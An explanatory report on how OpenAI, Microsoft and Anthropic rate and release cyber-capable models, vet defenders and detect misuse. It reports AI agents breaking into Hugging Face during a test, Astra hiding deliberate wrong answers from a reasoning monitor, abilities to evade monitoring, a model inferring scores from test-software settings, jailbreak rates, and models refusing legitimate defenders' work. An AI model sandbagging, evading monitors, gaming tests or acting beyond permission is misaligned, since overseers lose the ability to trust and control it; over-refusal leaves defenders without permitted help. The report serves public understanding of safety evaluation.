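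This saves work, because Microsoft builds many models for speed rather than advanced abilities. But a small model trained mainly for hacking could be dangerous without doing especially well on general reasoning. Microsoft's low-cost MAI Cyber 2 Flash is an example of how strong a specialized model can be. The software engineering tests might catch such a model, and Microsoft plans to test more directly for dangerous abilities as methods improve.

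If a model rates high or critical, Microsoft adds safeguards and rates it again. It may release the model only if the new rating is low or medium. Microsoft promises to pause development and release if it cannot reduce the risk enough. Staff must also argue in writing that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

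| Step | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | Dangerous abilities | General abilities that tend to come earlier |
| After adding safeguards | Keeps the capability rating and judges the remaining risk | Rates the model again |
| Condition for release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | New rating is low or medium, and benefits outweigh the remaining risk |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |

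OpenAI also used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards, but in 2025 it called that approach "flawed." Presumably a model could get a reassuringly low score just by refusing the test questions, even if a skilled jailbreaker could still get the answers. OpenAI now examines each safeguard separately.

### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that its staff had reached this conclusion the night before. The company introduced stricter security, including isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing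 cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

OpenAI had already been slowing down because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. The break-in did not involve Astra or misuse by a customer. It showed that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, so checks just before release come too late for some dangers.

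After the break-in, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also stopped research runs that could execute code or use the internet, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

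A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was some weeks late because of the pause after the break-in and the extra safety work afterward. The delay shows that OpenAI was willing to slow down, but not that its thresholds alone would have caused a delay.

While some of this work was on hold, OpenAI gathered more evidence about Astra. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The scoring was generous, because one complete success in five attempts earned full marks for a flaw. Astra may also have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case it could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw from memory.

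OpenAI therefore built its own version with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI ran this test with the abilities it gives vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

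The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections. It took another 12 hours to break out of the official version. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names.

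Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. It could have argued that Astra was only High, because its definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems and its published expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule out the Critical rating.

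### Why a Critical model can go on sale

**The Critical rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, while the release decision depends on what people can do with it once safeguards are in place.** OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a Critical model but do not forbid its release. A laboratory may likewise keep a dangerous virus if its containment is strong enough, even though the virus remains just as dangerous.

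For Astra, OpenAI considered disasters such as an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. It then asked whether a malicious user could get enough help from the model to cause one. It also had to consider attacks that Astra might start without a malicious user.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards reduced these risks enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, and OpenAI added classifiers, account monitoring and limits on advanced cyber work. It acknowledged that these protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of defenders.

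This reasoning is sound as long as the safeguards keep working and nobody steals the weights. It applies only to hosted access, since an open-weight release would remove most of those safeguards.

The remaining risk is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report because the full version could help attackers. The summary describes the safeguards and includes many test results, but it doesn't estimate the chance that someone could use Astra to cause severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership considered the fuller evidence and found the safeguards sufficient.

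ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had objected in general to this way of deciding. The blog, which follows AI companies' safety work, called the standard for High safeguards "super vague." A requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk, it pointed out, could apply to any dangerous capability. The objection seems right. A company could meet a clearer standard by stating how much time, money and skill an attacker must need to defeat the safeguards, and testing whether they hold against such an attacker. OpenAI's framework suggests measuring safeguards in roughly this way but sets no level that they must reach.

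### Can companies grade their own tests?

OpenAI designs most of its tests, sets the thresholds, interprets the results and then sells the model. Microsoft does much the same with its own models. Even so, they are not always lenient. OpenAI gave Astra the stricter cyber rating when it could have argued for the other one. But that rating only delayed the release by weeks and did not prevent OpenAI from selling the model. A company would find it much harder to be strict if its own rating meant cancelling a model.

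The thresholds also depend on judgement. For instance, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real problems from its own AI research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 78% of them, but OpenAI still placed it below High for self-improvement. A model at that level is supposed to be as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI also used other tests and may be right, but a reader could reasonably think that a model this good at debugging already meets that standard.

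The Critical level in biology is even harder to test, since nobody can safely ask a model to create a new weapon. OpenAI uses harmless substitute tasks, such as predicting how changes to a protein will affect it. The company admits that thresholds for several of these tests are hard to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to infer how many answers were correct.

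Tests of a model's abilities are also reliable only if the model is trying. OpenAI instructed Astra to answer some questions about dangerous knowledge incorrectly and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming.

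OpenAI had told Astra to underperform in this test, so the result does not show that it did so in the real ones. Hidden underperformance could not have lowered the cyber rating, which was already at the top of the scale. It could matter more in biology, where OpenAI relied on low scores to conclude that Astra was not Critical.

Outside testers can correct some of these problems. Irregular used its own challenges, SecureBio examined Astra's biological abilities, and four private companies looked for jailbreaks. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had limited time and could not finish testing how well Astra could do this while working as an agent. In its framework, OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's abilities only when it thinks this is necessary, and "when available and feasible."

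At Microsoft, experts independent of the team that built the model decide whether to bring in outsiders. This separation is useful, although the outsiders sometimes only review tests that Microsoft has already run.

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

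OpenAI's main defence is that it publishes a great deal, including results that reflect badly on its models. For example, OpenAI admits in Astra's system card that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Its employees can also request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and report suspected violations. Microsoft points to internal audits and board oversight, and argues that qualitative thresholds give it useful flexibility while the science is at an early stage. These are reasonable replies, but neither company's framework requires anyone independent to approve a model before it goes on sale.

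### Rules that change as models reach them

The 2025 Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. But OpenAI had not yet written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

Astra arrived before OpenAI had updated its safety framework. On August 18, eleven days after OpenAI said that it could not rule out a Critical rating, it had still not released the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Meanwhile, OpenAI had paused some work on Astra and continued other work under stricter controls.

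The rule was supposed to settle in advance what would happen when a model became as dangerous as Astra, but OpenAI worked out many of the requirements while a valuable product was waiting for release. OpenAI could reply that it was not yet certain Astra was Critical, and that it specified suitable controls as it went along. It also had little time, having released its first model with High cyber capability only in February.

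Under the stricter new requirements, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and made the model pass alignment tests before staff could use it. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

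Other revisions have loosened the rules. In the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promised to repeat its deeper assessment of a model at least every six months. The 2026 version requires this only after a material change in the model's risks, such as a new option for customers to fine-tune it. Microsoft also now reviews the framework every twelve months instead of every six. It says it wanted to match regulations and emerging industry practice. Microsoft still screens models for leading indicators every six months, so it would still have a chance to notice if a model had become more capable.

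Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. It argued that one developer pausing while less careful ones continued "could result in a world that is less safe." OpenAI's framework likewise lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

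Companies should revise their rules as they learn more, because a framework from 2023 would be a poor guide to the models of 2026. A revision is easier to trust when the company publishes it before a model reaches the threshold, because afterwards the company knows what it would lose under each possible wording.

### What happened when Microsoft skipped a review

Even a good safety procedure works only if developers follow it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that, according to former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

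Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4. It acknowledged that the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand, but said they later received approval.

The reported problem was that Bing behaved strangely towards users, not that anyone misused it. Small trials can reveal faults before many people encounter them, but the people in India were already using the model, so later approval could not protect them. The episode shows why both companies need to treat a limited public test as a release, especially now that a model may be able to do serious damage during one.

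Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention the joint board. It applies to models that Microsoft develops, and to other companies' models only if Microsoft retrains them with more than a third of the computing power used to create them. When Microsoft only resells an OpenAI model, it still includes the model in its general AI reviews but does not apply its thresholds for catastrophic misuse, so its customers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's judgement about those dangers.

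## How does restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users work?

OpenAI was able to sell Astra despite its Critical rating partly because ordinary customers do not get the model's full hacking ability. Under this approach, known as trusted access, a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it blocks for the public, so that defenders can use a dangerous ability without making it available to most attackers. The developer has to decide which applicants are defenders and make sure nobody else gets into their accounts.

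### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model had become unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so they could repair their software before attackers got a similar model.

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its own model, about 96% of the total support, and donated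 $2.5 million to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these before the announcement.

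Developers have a commercial reason to exaggerate such abilities. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention, but thought the caution was justified this time. Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Willison also looked up the OpenBSD fix and confirmed that the code around it was about 27 years old.

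In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organizations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's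 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### One model, two products

Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the strongest cyber tools, too many to choose by hand. Many other customers wanted such a capable model for work unrelated to security. In June, Anthropic therefore began selling the model in two forms, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. A US export-control order interrupted access that month, but both are still on sale.

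The current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, use the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos relaxes some of those limits. On a test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Most customers therefore lose little by using Fable. For hacking tests, Anthropic lists only the Mythos score, so outsiders can't use them to measure how much the safeguards limit Fable.

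Anthropic can relax the limits separately for each field. A security tester who gets access to Mythos still faces the limits on biology, and life scientists apply through a separate programme. Anthropic can also widen or withdraw a customer's access without training another model. The disadvantage is that Fable still has the dangerous abilities, so someone who gets past its safeguards could use them without being vetted.

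OpenAI also relaxes the safeguards on its general models for vetted users, and it trains separate cyber models. It built GPT-5.6-Cyber from its general model GPT-5.6 Sol, with extra training to find flaws, develop exploits and refuse less often. But GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short.

A company can also give people the results of a model's work without letting them instruct the model. Since August, businesses have been able to have Mythos scan their own code through Claude Security. They get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model. The list of flaws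 is still sensitive, since a thief could use it to plan an attack.

### How to get approved

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has had two levels, Blue and Red, since August. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 6. The table compares the two levels at each company that most security professionals would consider.

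| | Anthropic Defense Access | Anthropic Red Team Access | OpenAI Daybreak Blue | OpenAI Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Individuals and organizations | Organizations |
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking flaws and repairs | Advanced security tests and research into new flaws |
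| Newest general model with relaxed limits | Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Usually GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic's third level, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to pay each other. Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government and normally allows up to 25 users. Red Team Access allows up to 75.

**Identity.** Individuals who apply to Anthropic for access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also checks a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Its individual applicants need a paid account and a physical security key, a small device used to log in, so that a thief can't use the account with only a stolen password.

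Verifying someone's identity doesn't show that they have permission to test a particular system. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) therefore requires companies applying for Red Team Access with their own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. They must also provide evidence of their security work, such as staff certifications or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers and meets a few other conditions. Anthropic still relies on applicants to be truthful about which systems they test.

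Anthropic's programme forbids some uses at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI's terms for governments rule out offensive operations, and its contract for trusted access removes the usual limits on a customer's liability. That risk would make most reputable companies careful, but it might not deter someone using a stolen identity.

Anthropic normally keeps prompts and answers from Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse, but these records may describe flaws that a customer has not yet fixed. Some customers are exempt. Anthropic is also developing a system that would keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage and check them automatically.

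Getting into OpenAI's Daybreak does not entitle a customer to have its data deleted immediately. Customers who already have an immediate-deletion arrangement can use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest cyber model, only if they set up an additional safety system. They also need separate approval for that model and must connect from internet addresses that OpenAI has approved.

### What Microsoft's customers get

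Microsoft could use Mythos Preview on its own software from the start of Glasswing. According to Anthropic, Microsoft has since reported that the number of patches it releases will keep growing for some time. Customers who install those patches benefit even if they never use an AI model.

Microsoft's customers can also apply for Mythos through Foundry, the company's platform for AI models. They link their Microsoft cloud subscription to an Anthropic account, and Anthropic decides whether to approve them. Foundry offers all three levels of access. Most customers cannot yet join through Amazon's Bedrock platform, because it does not support human review of automated safety warnings. Cloud companies therefore have a commercial reason to build the monitoring that AI developers require.

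A hospital that cannot employ a testing team might benefit more from a Microsoft security product, such as the automated tester Perception, than from direct access to Mythos.

### How much can defenders fix before attackers catch up?

Trusted access gives defenders a head start, whose value depends on how quickly they repair their software. Suppose defenders know of 1,000 flaws when they get a new model, and fix half of the remaining ones every three months. If attackers get a comparable model after three months, they can look for the 500 flaws that are left, but if they get it after six months, only 250 are left.

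These numbers are assumptions, but real data exist for open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in this software. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so this percentage does not show how fast maintainers work.

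By May 22, Anthropic had counted 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 were patched and 1,499 were still open. If maintainers had fixed half of the remaining flaws every three months, they would have patched about 1,070 of the 1,499 by November 2. They patched only 532 flaws across the whole programme in that time, including newly reported ones. Even if all 532 had been among the 1,499, maintainers would have needed about eight and a half months to fix half of them.

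| Months before attackers get a comparable model | Flaws left if defenders fix half every 3 months (assumed) | Flaws left if defenders fix half every 8.5 months (estimated from Anthropic's count) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 78% |
| 6 | 25% | 61% |
| 12 | 6% | 38% |

The estimate is rough. Anthropic does not hear about every patch, so maintainers may have been faster than the estimate suggests. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that many reports turned out to be duplicates and no longer count, so the May figure may have been too high. But a patch protects people only once they install it, which takes more time.

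Meanwhile, the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic's models had produced almost 38,000 possible flaws by November. Outside firms had reviewed fewer than 6,400 of them, and about 94% of those reviewed were real. An attacker with a similar model could find some of the unreviewed flaws before Anthropic reports them.

**Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them.** Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to write patches. Willison recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably excludes flaws that were never patched.

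Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security launched, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, which was already available to the public. AI can help volunteers too. In the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, initially a sceptic, calls some AI-written patches "pretty good." But someone still has to check them, and a bad patch in Linux could break a great many machines.

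The head start was short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, wrote on May 13 that anyone could use the OpenAI model. He added that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when people gave it more guidance.

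AISI later found a larger difference between the two leading models. An updated Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. GPT-5.5's release still made much of the ability Anthropic was restricting available under OpenAI's safeguards instead of Anthropic's vetting. Because of those safeguards, attackers did not get everything that Glasswing's partners had.

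Open-weight models reached a similar level in November, seven months after Glasswing began. By then, defenders would have had about 20% of the original flaws left at the assumed rate, but about 56% at the estimated rate. AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, no company can keep that ability to itself for long, even if nobody else sets out to build a hacking model.

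OpenAI draws the same conclusion. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI co-founder Brockman described how the company had begun giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and how open-weight models then came within a few months of the best closed ones. He urged organizations to start repairing their systems immediately with whatever capable model they could get. OpenAI argues in *The defender’s window is closing* that defenders have a second advantage because they can give AI agents direct access to their own code. This helps a bank with private software, but not the maintainers of open-source software, whose code attackers can read too.

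Paying people to review and install patches may therefore protect more systems than restricting a model to vetted users for another month. Anthropic's main addition in August, a $35 million fund for open-source security, also consists of Claude credits. Credits help projects that have people ready to do the work, but overloaded volunteers may need a paid colleague more.

### How outsiders got into Mythos Preview

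At least one group got around Glasswing's restrictions on the first day. Bloomberg reported on April 21 that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview regularly since its announcement. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web, they had apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models.

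One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Meanwhile, Tech Brew (2026) noted that CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly had no access to the model.

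The group's members got in through a contractor's access and do not seem to have fooled anyone vetting applicants, so better identity checks on Glasswing's partners would not have stopped them. Choosing trustworthy partners does little good if a contractor's login and a guessable address are enough to reach the model.

The current rules address some of these weaknesses. Anthropic requires Red Team users to work on devices their organization controls and to have passed background checks. OpenAI's security keys and approved internet addresses would also make a stolen login less useful. None of this would stop an approved employee from misusing the model, which is a reason to monitor vetted users as well.

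A few people who were curious about unreleased models got in, but the general public did not, so the incident does not show that restriction was useless. The danger would have been much greater if those few people had copied the model's weights.

### Honest defenders who still get blocked

By August, leading AI models were refusing requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI measured the problem with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login check. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

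Blue made so little difference because it removed the filters around the model but not the refusals OpenAI had trained into it. In one test, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a Mac program that would read the login data stored in Chrome without the owner's permission. A professional tester could use such a program to show a company what an intruder might steal, but an intruder could also use it to steal the data.

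Blue can still be useful despite its low score on these requests, because it is meant for less risky work. But individuals cannot apply for Red, so independent researchers who report flaws for rewards may be unable to get the help that a company's testers receive. Anthropic similarly reserves exploit development for organizations, but lets individuals use Mythos for other defensive work.

Vetting can also reject people who ought to qualify. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company described being rejected after passing the identity check, even though Anthropic had approved them immediately. One post cannot show how common this is. OpenAI has also apologized for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed some Blue users' access and asked them to apply again. Its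 support staff cannot overrule a rejection or explain the checks behind it.

A company trying to keep criminals out will inevitably reject some legitimate applicants. Applicants should at least be able to learn why they were rejected and ask a person to review the decision. Anthropic usefully lets them reapply after seven days with better evidence, though it too reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion.

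### Who gains and who is left out?

All eleven partners named at Glasswing's launch are based in the United States, and most are very large companies. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and got the new model before most of their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security start-up with good engineers may lose customers only because a larger rival got the model first.

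Poorer countries face more obstacles. Anthropic's test of whether an attack could affect 100 million people favours widely used software over systems such as a small country's payment system. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Even where it does, a volunteer must pay for an account and a security key.

The best argument for starting with large companies is that their fixes protect many other people. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Kenya benefits as soon as it installs the update, without paying for Mythos or passing a background check. Giving the clinic the model first would protect far fewer machines. This argument does not apply to software developed in Kenya, or to old equipment that no longer gets updates.

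Both companies have also widened access. Open-source maintainers and independent researchers can now apply to Anthropic, which aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. OpenAI reports that it has approved 2,000 organizations. After attacks on water systems, it offered US water utilities and states technical help and up to $1 million in credits. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that OpenAI also puts its cyber models into security firms' products, so smaller organizations can get help indirectly.

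Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of defenders need such tools, so 2,000 organizations is still a small number. Selling through established security firms also reinforces those firms' advantage, even when it helps their customers. Anthropic does not yet let approved firms use these relaxed safeguards in products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. This precaution is sensible, but it makes it harder for a newcomer to compete by building a better assistant.

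OpenAI has argued that the best defensive tools should not be concentrated in a few hands. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic helps, because a defender rejected by one can apply to the other. But both companies are choosing among their own customers, some of whom compete with each other. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, and it would have no reason to favour a large customer.

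## How do companies block and punish misuse, and how well does it work?

Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude have not been through the vetting that gives defenders stronger tools. To stop misuse by these users, companies rely on what they can detect in a conversation or an account. OpenAI says it protects against cyber misuse in layers, by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers around it, and later detecting and disrupting abuse. Companies may then ban users, report them to the police or sue them.

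The layers differ in how much information the company has when it acts. A model's refusal may be based on only a sentence or two. An investigator can read months of activity, but by then the user may already have got what they wanted.

### What a refusal rate measures

Training a model to refuse harmful requests takes the fewest resources of any safeguard, because nobody else has to review the request. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the share that got through by about four-fifths. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement.

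This is a real improvement, but attackers can try again, so it doesn't mean that Astra stops 91.5% of them. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse similar ones, so 59% may be too high for someone who keeps rewording the same question, though it may be too low for someone who learns from each refusal. An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If most of Astra's failures came from a single technique, anyone who knew that technique could succeed almost every time.

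The test also doesn't measure whether the answers would have helped a criminal or how often the model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI gave no matching figure for harmless requests when it announced these results.

Developers keep attacking their own safeguards. OpenAI uses automated attackers to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and retests old ones to make sure they still fail. It also has a team on call around the clock to respond to new discoveries. CyberScoop reported that government testers found a jailbreak so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching it. The testers had unusually deep access, which is a good argument for granting it, since an attacker might eventually have found the same weakness and kept it secret.

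### Classifiers and the problem of false alarms

Classifiers that check requests and answers can stop a harmful exchange even when the model fails to refuse. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. These can help when a jailbreak disguises the wording of a request but the model still has to work out what the user wants.

A simpler method works well for known child abuse images. A company can compute a digital fingerprint, or hash, of an uploaded image and compare it with the fingerprints of known images. This produces few false alarms, but it cannot recognise new images. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced another detection tool, guidance for developers and support for police investigators on November 16, 2026.

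Most misuse has no list of known examples to compare with, so a classifier has to estimate how suspicious a conversation looks. Suppose 100 of 10 million chatbot conversations are malicious, and a detector flags 95% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would catch 95 malicious conversations but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

A detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand can still be wrong about 99% of the conversations it flags, because malicious conversations are so rare. OpenAI had the same problem with detectors for GPT-2's text, but the rarity of malicious conversations makes it much worse here.

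If the company blocked everything the detector flagged, it would interrupt about 105 harmless conversations for every malicious one. If reviewers checked each flag instead, at five minutes each, they would need about 840 hours, or a week's full-time work for 21 people. They would also read around 10,000 harmless private conversations.

A second automatic check could reduce this work. If it kept 95% of the real cases and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, reviewers would have about 90 real cases and 100 false ones to read, but the company would miss five more malicious conversations. The second check would probably do less well, because two classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a realistic murder scene in a novel.

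False alarms also affect some users more than others. Most people who ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet will never trigger a cyber classifier, but a security engineer might trigger it in one conversation out of twenty. With ten such conversations a day, the engineer would trigger it every other day, even if the overall error rate were only 0.1%.

OpenAI warned customers that Astra's checks can interrupt long-running agent tasks and work that does not seem related to cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that looks for the model acting without permission. When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that uses the API, the task stops, so a business that runs such software overnight may find the work unfinished in the morning.

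A company can limit the damage from mistakes by matching its response to how confident it is that misuse is occurring. Weak evidence might justify a more careful answer or a request for context, while closing an account should require much stronger evidence.

### Closer checks on some accounts

The same detector is more useful when the company already has reason to suspect the people it is checking. Suppose the company uses other evidence, such as earlier violations, to identify a group of accounts that produced 100,000 of the 10 million conversations, including 60 of the 100 malicious ones.

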